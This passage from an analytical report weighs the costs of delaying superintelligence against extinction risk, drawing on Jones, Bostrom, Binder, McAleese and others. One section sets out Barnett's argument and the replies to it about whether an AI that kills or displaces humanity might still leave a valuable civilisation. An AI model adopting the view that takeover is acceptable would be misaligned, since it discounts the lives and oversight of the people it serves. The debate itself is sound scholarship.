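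A ceiling on utility is easier to accept for a fixed list of goods than for a future with new inventions. A rich person a thousand years ago could buy more bread and more horses but couldn't buy antibiotics. Houlden (2024), in a footnote to *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post about Jones's paper, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who thinks the ceiling might rise as new products appear. If it does, Jones's more cautious results are too cautious. Medicine is the most obvious example of such a product, and Jones's second model treats it separately.

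### Trading lives for lives

In the second model, the planner chooses once whether to launch AI or never launch it. Launching carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. Mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the working paper's figures for the highest risk at which the planner would still launch.

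| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The two more risk-averse planners value halving mortality far more than infinite wealth. Utility from consumption has a ceiling, so extra consumption can add only a limited amount, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year that extinction would take. Jones says longer lives and existential risk are in the same units.

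Most of the 29% comes from a simple comparison. Jones in effect discounts the future at 1% a year, and people also face a 1% chance of dying each year, so the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of life. Halving mortality raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. The launch is worthwhile on these grounds alone if

(1 − risk) × 67 > 50

which is true for any risk below 25%. Houlden derives the same figure. Faster growth adds the other four points.

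Bostrom's comparison of 1,400 years with 40 has the same form. His limit of 97% is higher than Jones's because he assumes much better medicine and does not discount future years. With Bostrom's death rates and Jones's 1% discounting, the limit would be about 69% (this report's calculation). Bostrom and Jones start from different traditions and disagree mainly about what medicine will achieve and how much distant years matter.

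Jones doesn't estimate the probability that AI would halve mortality. The next table applies his formula to the three versions of the medical premise, treating each as a permanent cut in everyone's death rate. It assumes 10% growth and a *γ* of 2. The figures are this report's calculations, except those in the first and fourth rows.

| Cut in the death rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
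| 4% (low version) | 6.8% |
| One third (middle version) | 21% |
| One half (Jones's assumption) | 29% |
| 90% (high version) | 48% |

Someone who thinks AI will mainly speed up drug discovery should therefore accept only slightly more risk than someone who expects no medical benefit.

These limits all apply to a choice between launching and never launching, so they have the same weakness as Bostrom's 97%. Jones notes in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply only at that point.

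His model can also be used to calculate how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. The figures below are this report's own calculations. They keep 10% growth, halved mortality and a *γ* of 2, and assume the planner can launch either now or in a year.

| Risk of launching now | Fall needed from a year's delay (percentage points) | Fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
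| 1% | 0.64 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.56 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.46 | 5% |
| 29% | 0.08 | 0.3% |

At a 29% risk, launching AI is barely better than never launching it, so the planner loses almost nothing by waiting a year, and even a tiny improvement in safety justifies the delay. At low risks, the fall in risk needed to justify waiting is close to the break-even figures from counting deaths, even though Jones's method values wealth and discounts the future.

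A lower discount rate can reduce or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lowers mortality. With infinite consumption, a *γ* of 2 and no change in mortality, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If mortality halves, it raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality permanently increases population growth, which almost cancels out the discounting. The future with AI becomes about eleven times as valuable as the one without it. Jones shows that the acceptable risk can be high even without permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%.

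The 91% figure is mathematically correct, but it is a poor guide to what people who care about the future should do. It depends on the population growing without limit and on no safer launch being possible later.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

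### Adding a pause

In one of two extensions to Jones's first model, Houlden let the economy grow at 2% a year without AI. In Jones's version, the economy never grows again after the planner turns off the AI, so Houlden's planner gives up less growth by stopping. With 10% growth with AI, a 1% annual risk of extinction and nearly logarithmic utility, the planner runs AI for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total risk from about 31% to 14% (this report's calculation). More risk-averse planners no longer run it at all.

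He then let the planner pause for six months before turning the AI on. The pause lowered the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and AI afterwards produced growth of 30% a year. In the best case, the pause raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In most cases it lowered that value by around 0.4%. It helped only when risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk.

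A pause for safety helps the planners who care least about danger, because they plan to take much more of it. By Jones's original stopping rule, a planner with logarithmic utility would run this AI for 80 years, at a total risk of 55%. Lowering the hazard by a tenth would cut that risk by almost four percentage points. A planner with a *γ* of 2 would run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 5%, and the same reduction in hazard would cut that risk by only half a point (the report's own calculations). Both planners would have to wait six months for the growth.

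In Bostrom's terms, Houlden's two cases correspond to safety progress of about 10% and 19% a year. At a 5% risk and 10% progress, the best wait is also zero under Bostrom's simple model, so the two agree fairly well. Houlden's pause has a small benefit because the starting risk is low. With the launch risk at 10% and mortality halved, a year's delay would have to remove only 5% of the risk to be worthwhile, and both of his cases would easily exceed that.

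Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and found that the planner usually shouldn't pause. In August 2025, he noted that the code for this part contained an error and had missed better solutions. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some cases, so the original table isn't reliable evidence against pausing.

His model includes economic growth but not medical progress, so it doesn't count patients who would die while the planner waits. He points out that the reductions in risk he assumes depend on someone investing in safety research during the pause.

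### Buying safety with money

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turns from how much risk to accept to how much people should spend to reduce it. He starts with the COVID pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through lower economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

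If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified.

This amount is what people should pay to remove the whole risk. If the money would remove only a fifth of it, the same reasoning supports about $1,000 a person each year, or a little over 1% of GDP (the report's own calculation). Jones's full model, which accounts for how well the spending works, supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

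The amount is very uncertain. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, an investment newsletter, gives two of the paper's estimates: 5.9% of GDP when safety measures remove 20% of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% when future generations count as well. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

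The conclusion that spending should be large is more robust than any of these estimates, because it requires only ordinary values of life and a risk of around 1%. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, and that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify this without any appeal to people in the far future.

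The same values also give a price for delay. In the middle version of the medical premise, 20 million people eventually lose about 12 years of life each for a year's delay. At $250,000 per year of life, that is roughly $7,300 for every person alive (the report's own calculation, which applies the American value to everyone). This is about as much as a year and a half of safety spending at Jones's $5,000 per person a year. If a billion dollars of extra research would reduce the risk as much as a few more months would, spending the money first would lower the risk without postponing the medical gains. Delay makes more sense for work that money can't speed up, such as watching how a system behaves over a long period.

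### When faster growth is safer

Every model discussed so far assumes that going faster is more dangerous. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this assumption is often wrong for technology as a whole. They distinguish between state risk, which builds up as long as people live with a dangerous technology, and transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. Nuclear weapons pose a state risk because each year that countries possess them brings another chance of war. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same distinction to compare rules for pacing AI.

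Suppose all danger is state risk and depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total hazard that humanity faces is then

∫ *δ*(*A*) / (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, so the total risk falls. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stretch of technology with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, and that life is safe on the other side. The chance of catastrophe is 22% if the crossing takes 50 years and 12% if it takes 25 (the report's own calculations). Stopping halfway is the worst choice, because the risk continues forever and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 condition. That world may have been safer than today's, but its people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again.

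This argument doesn't show that the danger will ever fall, and if later technologies stay dangerous, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. To explain why the danger might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, they lose less by giving up a little consumption, and the lives they protect are worth more. The same rise in the value of life makes Jones's planner stop. Risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution has done in some countries. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. People who expect faster growth are also more careful now, because they have more to lose.

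With transition risk, the result is less clear. If each new technology carries a one-time risk, doing the experiments sooner changes when the danger comes but not how much there is. Doing many at once could be more dangerous than doing them one after another, perhaps because the same few experts have to watch them all. In a passage from a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk in that case. The safest speed is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They write in the abstract of that version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

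The argument that delaying AI leads to more deaths has the same structure. Disease is a state risk for each person, because each year with present medicine brings another chance of dying from it. Launching superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. People who worry more about disease will want to hurry, but those more worried about the launch have no reason to unless hurrying also makes it safer.

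Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all technologies speed up together, but they also give an example in which they don't. The hazard at time *t* is *A* / (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. Technology adds danger, while safety improves over time at a pace nobody can change. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever (this report's calculation). If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, that chance is zero.

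This exception is close to the situation that people who want to slow AI down describe. They think capabilities are advancing quickly while safety research needs time. If they're right, slowing capabilities alone lowers the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result doesn't apply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all research. Their result is a much better argument against slowing science in general, or against a pause that also stops safety work, than against slowing capabilities alone.

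### Waiting to learn about harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) look at a different benefit of going slowly. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors, but people might misuse it, and society learns over time how dangerous it is. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Jones says this result depends on costs being at least partly irreversible, and Gans (2024) calls it a precautionary motive for delay.

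Suppose a medical AI would save 10,000 lives in its first year if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would lead to 500,000 deaths before anyone could correct it. Suppose also that a year of study would reveal the flaw. In expectation, waiting that year would lose 9,500 lives and save 25,000. Waiting would probably not be worthwhile if study couldn't reveal the flaw, or if doctors could withdraw the system as soon as the first patients died.

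Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can call for slower adoption if the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains. The published version also requires the damage to be large. Doubling both numbers in the example doubles both the lives lost by waiting and the lives saved by it, so a more powerful system gives no reason to hurry. The acceleration premise is ambiguous in the same way, because an AI that could do a century of medical research in ten years might also do a century of weapons research in that time.

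The model assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes. If society learned only by using the technology, slow adoption would also slow the learning, and a limited early release might be better than a general delay. Nobody can learn from extinction, so during a delay people have to learn from weaker systems, tests or accidents that they survive.

Companies in this model are likely to adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule applying equally to every sector helps but usually can't bring adoption to its best level. The best rules differ by sector, so regulators could slow adoption where misuse would be most harmful without slowing it as much in hospitals.

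## What changes when future generations count

Most of the calculations so far have taken *N* to be the number of people now alive, roughly 8 billion. On the impersonal view, *N* is far larger. Bostrom estimated how large it could be and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. The calculations in this section are the report's own unless credited otherwise.

### The loss from settling the universe late

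In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live at once if humans settled the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars, so if each star supported 10¹⁰ people, the total would be 10²³. The number would be far larger if computers could simulate human minds. Bostrom assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Each computer could then run 10²⁵ minds, for a total of 10³⁸ across the supercluster.

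If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even with only biological humans, the loss would be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, since bringing settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom's answer is that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future lasts *L* years and each year is equally good. A delay of *T* years loses a share *T*/*L* of its value. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *r*, it is worthwhile (ignoring the chance that the launch fails anyway) when

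*r* × *L* > *T*

If the future lasts a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over ten million, because galaxies last for billions of years. Safety matters more than speed because the future could last so long, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. The number of people per star doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

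The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life matters just as much if it comes later. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds under somewhat weaker assumptions, for example if only one important part of what makes the future good adds up in this way. He advises utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to minimise existential risk.

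The same paper gives different advice to anyone who counts only existing people. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction matters because it would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom considers that a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't override everything else. If medicine might keep some of them alive long enough to see it, they have much more to lose from extinction, but they also have to survive until that medicine arrives. Speed then becomes far more important, and they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 timing model works out that trade-off.

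### One pause, with and without future people

Suppose a ten-year pause would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, the pause saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. Even on the low assumption about medicine, it leads to 25 million deaths, about three times as many.

The next table shows how many future lives would be enough to reverse that verdict. The last column shows how long that many births would take at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year.

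| Assumption about medicine | Deaths from the ten-year pause | Future lives needed to justify it | Years of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 million | 17 billion | 130 |
| Middle | 200 million | 192 billion | 1,500 |
| High | 560 million | 552 billion | 4,200 |
| Ceiling | 620 million | 612 billion | 4,700 |

With a trillion future lives, the pause saves about a billion lives in expectation and passes in every row. This result doesn't depend on space travel or simulated minds, because another 5,000 years of ordinary life on Earth would be enough to reach a trillion lives. Our species has already existed for about 300,000 years.

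*Astronomical Waste* gives much larger numbers, but they are needed only if a pause would reduce risk very little. If it reduced risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point instead of a tenth, the required number of future lives would be a thousand times larger, or 620 trillion at the ceiling.

Supporters of a pause have published calculations of this kind. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a LessWrong post, compares superintelligence in 2034 with superintelligence in 2100. It assumes a 50% chance of a good outcome in 2034 and a 70% chance in 2100, after 66 more years of safety research. It values a good outcome in 2034 at $10²⁶, the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths, and subtracts $10²⁴ for the people who would die or suffer during the delay. A bad outcome costs $10¹⁸, based on at least a trillion lost future lives at a million dollars each, which is too small to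 affect the result. The expected value is then about $5 × 10²⁵ for launching in 2034 and about $7 × 10²⁵ for waiting until 2100.

In this calculation, waiting 66 years loses only 1% of the value of a good future, so raising the chance of success from 50% to 50.5% would be enough to justify the wait. The author writes that no reasonable choice of numbers would reverse this conclusion, but counting only people now alive can. For them, removing 20 percentage points of risk would save about 1.6 billion lives in expectation, while a 66-year delay leads to 4.1 billion deaths at the ceiling.

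A commenter on the post objected that a bad outcome for humans might still have value. The standard example is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips because someone gave it that goal. The commenter argued that if agents like that had even a little value, a universe full of them would have a lot. The author conceded that anyone who considers that outcome good can use the same formula to support rushing ahead.

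### Would an AI civilisation be a loss?

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett argues that supporters of delay borrow the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* without noticing that it may not apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone could leave nobody to build a civilisation, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity would still exist, and might settle the galaxy and fill it with minds whose lives were worth living. Utilitarians are supposed to care about well-being regardless of who has it, so he says that those who still regard AI takeover as the loss of the entire future must be attached to the human species as such.

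He compares an AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of generations, in which everyone now alive will die and people who don't yet exist will take over the world. He doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse from an impartial point of view. He still calls extinction a devastating tragedy because it would kill 8 billion people, but he thinks those deaths should be weighed against the deaths that delay would cause.

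He is right that the original argument doesn't favour biological humans. The larger of Bostrom's two estimates is entirely of simulated minds. Bostrom also defines an existential risk as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically limit its potential. By that definition, an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the AI's civilisation would be much less valuable than the one it replaced.

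Let *v* be the value of the AI's future as a share of the value of a human one. Preventing a takeover then saves the people alive at the time and a share 1 − *v* of the future's value. With a trillion future lives and *v* at 50%, the ten-year pause described above is worth 508 million lives in expectation, enough to justify it on the middle assumption about medicine but not the high one. With *v* at 90%, it is worth 108 million, enough only on the low assumption. With 10²³ future lives, the pause would be justified in every row even if *v* were 99.9999%. So if the future is large, Barnett's argument requires AI civilisations to be, on average, almost exactly as good as human ones, or better.

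Many of Barnett's critics doubt that an AI's experiences would have any value. One argued that animals evolved to feel happiness because it helped them survive, and that AI systems have no such history. Even an AI capable of happiness might produce little of it while pursuing some other goal. Barnett replied that popular theories of consciousness imply that a sufficiently sophisticated machine would be conscious. He expects AI systems to have a mixture of goals, as humans do, including some about their own mental states, partly because training by reward resembles how animals learn.

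Nobody can yet settle whether AI minds would be conscious, but this uncertainty reduces *v* without making it zero. If there is a 50% chance that AI minds feel nothing, and they would otherwise be as valuable as humans, *v* is 50%. Barnett complains that few supporters of delay explicitly argue that AI won't be conscious, and that many of them probably believe it will be. That's a fair complaint about the debate, but being conscious wouldn't be enough to make an AI's life good.

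Other critics said that what matters is what people value, which includes much more than experience. Humans pass on their values to their children through genes and culture, so the next generation will share most of them, but a misaligned AI probably won't. One critic added that people inherit obligations from the past and owe something to the future, so the present generation has no right to hand the world to AI. Barnett asked whose values these are, since people disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds. He also pointed out that AI systems learn from human data, so they would not be random minds.

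The comparison with North Americans is weaker than it looks, because most people would object to a future in which nobody shared their concern for friendship, fairness or beauty, whatever continent its inhabitants came from. But the critics' position gives up strict impartiality. One of them readily accepted this, saying that he valued the survival of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and that he didn't need utilitarianism to think extinction would be terrible.

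Barnett suspects that most people care less about the species than this. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years of utopia, followed by painless death and colonisation by sentient aliens. In the second, they get two hellish years, followed by painful death and replacement by new humans. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but that shows only that they wouldn't accept horrific suffering to preserve humanity. A test of how much they care about preserving it would have to give living people the same lives in both futures and change only what came afterwards.

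The disagreement then turned to the burden of proof. A critic said that Barnett's claim that AI and human civilisations have comparable value was a strong one, and that he couldn't establish it by calling the alternative speciesist. Barnett answered that nobody has good evidence either way. AI might have better values than humans, he said, in which case delay could entrench worse ones. He saw no more reason to default to delay than to acceleration, and he thought a slight lean one way, such as 51% to 49%, was too fragile to justify a pause.

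But one mistake is easier to correct than the other. People who delay and later learn that AI minds would live very good lives can still create them, unless the pause never ends, but nobody will be able to undo a takeover by an AI that turns out to feel nothing. Several of Barnett's critics made versions of this argument, which seems the best reply to him because it doesn't require preferring humans. One critic suggested using the extra time to make whichever civilisation emerges, human or AI, more cooperative. The reply works only if delay teaches people something useful about AI minds or gives them more control over which ones they create.

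Barnett also turned the charge of undervaluing human life against his opponents. Many supporters of a pause had told him it could be worthwhile even if billions of people died early as a result. He thinks this puts people who may never exist ahead of people who do. On the impersonal view, future people can outweigh present people only because there are more of them, as with any larger group. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject the impersonal view, whether or not AI is conscious.

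### Long shots and distant lives

Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers can lead to strange conclusions. If the future might hold 10²³ lives, an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, about 12 times the number of people now alive. Anyone who strictly maximized expected lives saved would let everyone now alive die for that chance.

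Few people would accept that, and nobody can estimate such a small probability. The same action might also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. Barnett similarly calls this kind of calculation unstable. He thinks people know very little about which present actions will improve the world millions of years from now, so they should focus on effects they can predict with some confidence.

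This doubt is strongest against someone who admits that a pause would hardly change the risk but supports it because the future is so large. It is much weaker against Kokotajlo, who estimates that a one-year pause would cut the risk by ten percentage points, which would justify the pause even if future people counted for nothing. Arguments that count only existing people can also rest on a small chance of a huge benefit. Bostrom argued in 2003 that there was at least a 1% chance that some people then alive would live to enjoy a settled universe, and that this chance could have astronomical expected value for them.

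Another objection is that the future may be short. According to Harris, in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that if the risks to humanity are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. The case for reducing the risks is stronger when they are lower, because surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to follow.

If humanity had a 20% chance of going extinct each century, it would last five centuries on average, long enough for about 65 billion births at the present rate. That many births would justify the ten-year pause on the low assumption about medicine but not on the middle one. With a 1% risk per century, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and the resulting 1.3 trillion births would justify the pause in every row of the table.

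Supporters of delay can reply that the risk won't stay high, because a safe superintelligence would protect people against other dangers. If so, a safe launch would secure a very long future. But this is an additional claim about what AI can do, and the astronomical estimates depend on that claim or on some other reason to expect the risk to fall.

The case for a pause also depends on the size of the AI risk, because a lower risk leaves less for a pause to remove. Many longtermists, who hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, name AI as the leading existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) therefore treats doubts about AI risk as doubts about longtermism more broadly. Such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

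Discounting can reduce the weight of future lives even faster. At 1% a year, all future births at the present rate would count the same as 13 billion lives today. The ten-year pause would then be close to the break-even point on the low assumption about medicine and would fall short on the others. At 0.1%, future births would count for 130 billion lives, still too few for the pause to break even on the middle assumption. At 0.01%, they would count for 1.3 trillion, enough for the pause to break even in every row of the table.

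Space settlement adds little to the value of the future if the discount rate stays fixed. At 1% a year, 10³⁸ lives 10,000 years from now would together count for less than a hundred-thousandth of one life today. Bostrom says his argument still works with some discounting, but the rate would have to be extremely low or fall over time.

Bostrom notes that most utilitarians reject discounting lives merely because they come later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 148 deaths in 500 years, which is hard to defend. Discounting future people because they may never exist is much more reasonable. That adjustment is the same as allowing for the chance of extinction, so applying it to an estimate that already includes the risk each century would count that risk twice.

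### When waiting endangers the future

Delaying AI does almost no harm to future generations unless humanity goes extinct in the meantime. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause that extinction, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. Even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival therefore has a reason to hurry.

Damon Binder (2021) built a simple model of this choice. In each year before the launch, humanity has a probability *b* of going extinct from other causes. A launch at time *t* succeeds with probability *P*(*t*), which rises as safety research progresses. Success ends all other existential risks, and failure means extinction. The goal is to maximise the chance of success, which is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by *P*(*t*).

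Waiting slightly longer raises *P* by a proportion *P*′/*P* per year and lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by a proportion *b* per year. The best date comes when these are equal:

*P*′(*t*) / *P*(*t*) = *b*

For example, if a year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, the proportional gain is 2.5%. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of extinction from other causes during that year is below about 2.4%.

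If safety research reduces the launch risk at a steady rate *r*, Binder's condition means launching when that risk has fallen to

*b* / (*b* + *r*)

This is the threshold in Bostrom's timing model, except that humanity's chance of extinction replaces a person's chance of death and the hazard after a successful launch is zero. The threshold is about 1% if safety progress is 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, Binder's example figures. At the same rate of progress, Bostrom's threshold for living people is 18.6%.

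The next table compares the best waits. It uses safety progress of 10% a year throughout.

| Launch risk today | Wait for people now alive (Bostrom) | Wait for humanity, 0.1% background risk | Wait for humanity, 0.003% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years | 49 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 62 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 71 years |

The two perspectives differ most when safety research is slow. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, humanity should launch at once under Bostrom's simple model, but wait 170 years under Binder's model with a background risk of 0.1%.

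Even when future generations count, humanity shouldn't wait forever to launch superintelligence. If the background risk of extinction from other causes never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct without superintelligence, so at some point even a very dangerous launch is better than waiting. If a launch today had a 50% chance of success and the background risk were 0.1% a year, a launch more than 693 years from now would be worse than one today, even if it were perfectly safe.

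Demanding near-perfect safety can also be a mistake. One forum participant guessed that a strong longtermist would want the risk of extinction from AGI to be below one in ten billion before launching it. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% each year, reaching that level would take 212 years. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 19% chance of going extinct in the meantime.

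Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that governments and companies would accept larger risks, because they care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war. By the same formula, it should launch the AI once the risk from launching falls below about 9%. If researchers published a technique that cut that risk from 12% to 6%, the government would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%.

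The answer depends heavily on the background risk, which Binder assumed for illustration. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated this risk using figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He first added up the state risks. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. Natural pandemics and all other natural risks add 1 in 10,000 each. Together these come to about 0.003% a year.

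McAleese guessed that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. He wrote that if state risks were the only other danger, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

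New technologies are a bigger problem. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 from two broader groups of human-made risks. McAleese combined these into a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and treated them as transition risks, which he calls step risks. A safe superintelligence might help people through these transitions, so it would be better to have it before the other technologies.

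Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.09% a year, almost the same as Binder's figure, so removing one percentage point of AI risk each year would still be worth much more. The answer could change if the whole 8% arrived in a single year. If a launch just before that year had a 40% chance of catastrophe, launching just afterwards would be better only if the AI risk had fallen to about 34.5%, which would take five and a half years at McAleese's rate. Launching before the dangerous year would therefore be better than launching soon after it, although waiting much longer could be better than either.

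McAleese's estimate of one point a year is the weakest part of his case. He based it on a guess that faster and slower periods of research would roughly balance out. A reviewer doubted that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% would take as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%. If progress slows as the easiest problems run out, the argument for another year of delay weakens over time, even if the first years are well worth it. The reviewer also questioned the assumption, which Binder shares, that a safe superintelligence would remove every other existential risk. If it removed only half, launching early would prevent fewer catastrophes and the best delay would be longer.

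McAleese preferred to slow all dangerous technologies together while speeding up research on safety and defence, so that people could postpone superintelligence without first facing engineered pathogens or advanced nanotechnology. He accepted that this might require more coordination than countries can manage. Without that coordination, he thought another year of delay might still reduce total risk, but a delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise, because other new technologies would eventually add more risk each year than alignment research removed.

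## How fast progress supports both speed and caution

The models described so far treat the medical benefit and the danger as separate numbers, so anyone can combine a large benefit with a small risk or the reverse. But both depend on how capable AI becomes and how quickly. Someone who comes to believe that AI will fit a century of medical progress into ten years has to revise their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe and the time available for testing, as well as the number of lives saved. People who share that belief can therefore favor anything from developing AI as fast as possible to banning it worldwide.

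### Cures and weapons draw on the same knowledge

Stopping ageing with AI would require understanding human cells well enough to control how they grow, repair themselves and die. Much of that knowledge would also help someone design a virus that the body can't fight. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks that in general, the better people understand the world, the more good and harm a small group can do. He quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs".

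Nielsen worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, simple and cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects scientists working under present institutions to find some eventually, and he thinks superintelligence would make that happen much sooner. Researchers have already made mousepox far more lethal by accident, and later work made it deadly even to vaccinated mice, which raised the worry that a similar change might work in smallpox. He adds that even an AI that obeyed its users perfectly could do enormous damage if those users were a doomsday cult.

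Anyone who raises their estimate of what AI can do for medicine should usually raise their estimate of its danger too. But medical benefit and danger don't always rise together. A program that designs proteins can help find drugs without having plans of its own, so it won't try to seize power, although someone might misuse it. The order of inventions also matters, because a new pathogen is less dangerous if doctors already have a vaccine. However, developing a weapon doesn't require most of the steps that slow medicine down, such as phase 3 trials and securing insurance coverage.

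The dangers are harder to describe than the cures, which may make them seem less real. Amodei could go through the major diseases one at a time. Nielsen points out that any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and that anyone who thinks of one has good reason not to publish it. This explains why the warnings are vague, but it isn't in itself a reason to believe them.

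The table below uses the formula from Bostrom's timing model to show how much the link matters. In the base case, a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year, and a successful launch raises average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions. All the results are this report's own calculations.

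| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| Life expectancy after launch of 60 years | 10.8 years | 6.4% |
| Life expectancy after launch of 60 years, initial risk of 10% | 4.2 years | 6.4% |
| Initial risk of 50% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Mortality before launch halved by earlier AI | 6.6 years | 10.0% |
| Mortality before launch doubled by misuse of earlier AI | None | 20% |
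| Safety progress of 20% a year | 3.2 years | 9.8% |

The differences between rows are more reliable than the dates, since the model's constant death rate makes most of the waits too short.

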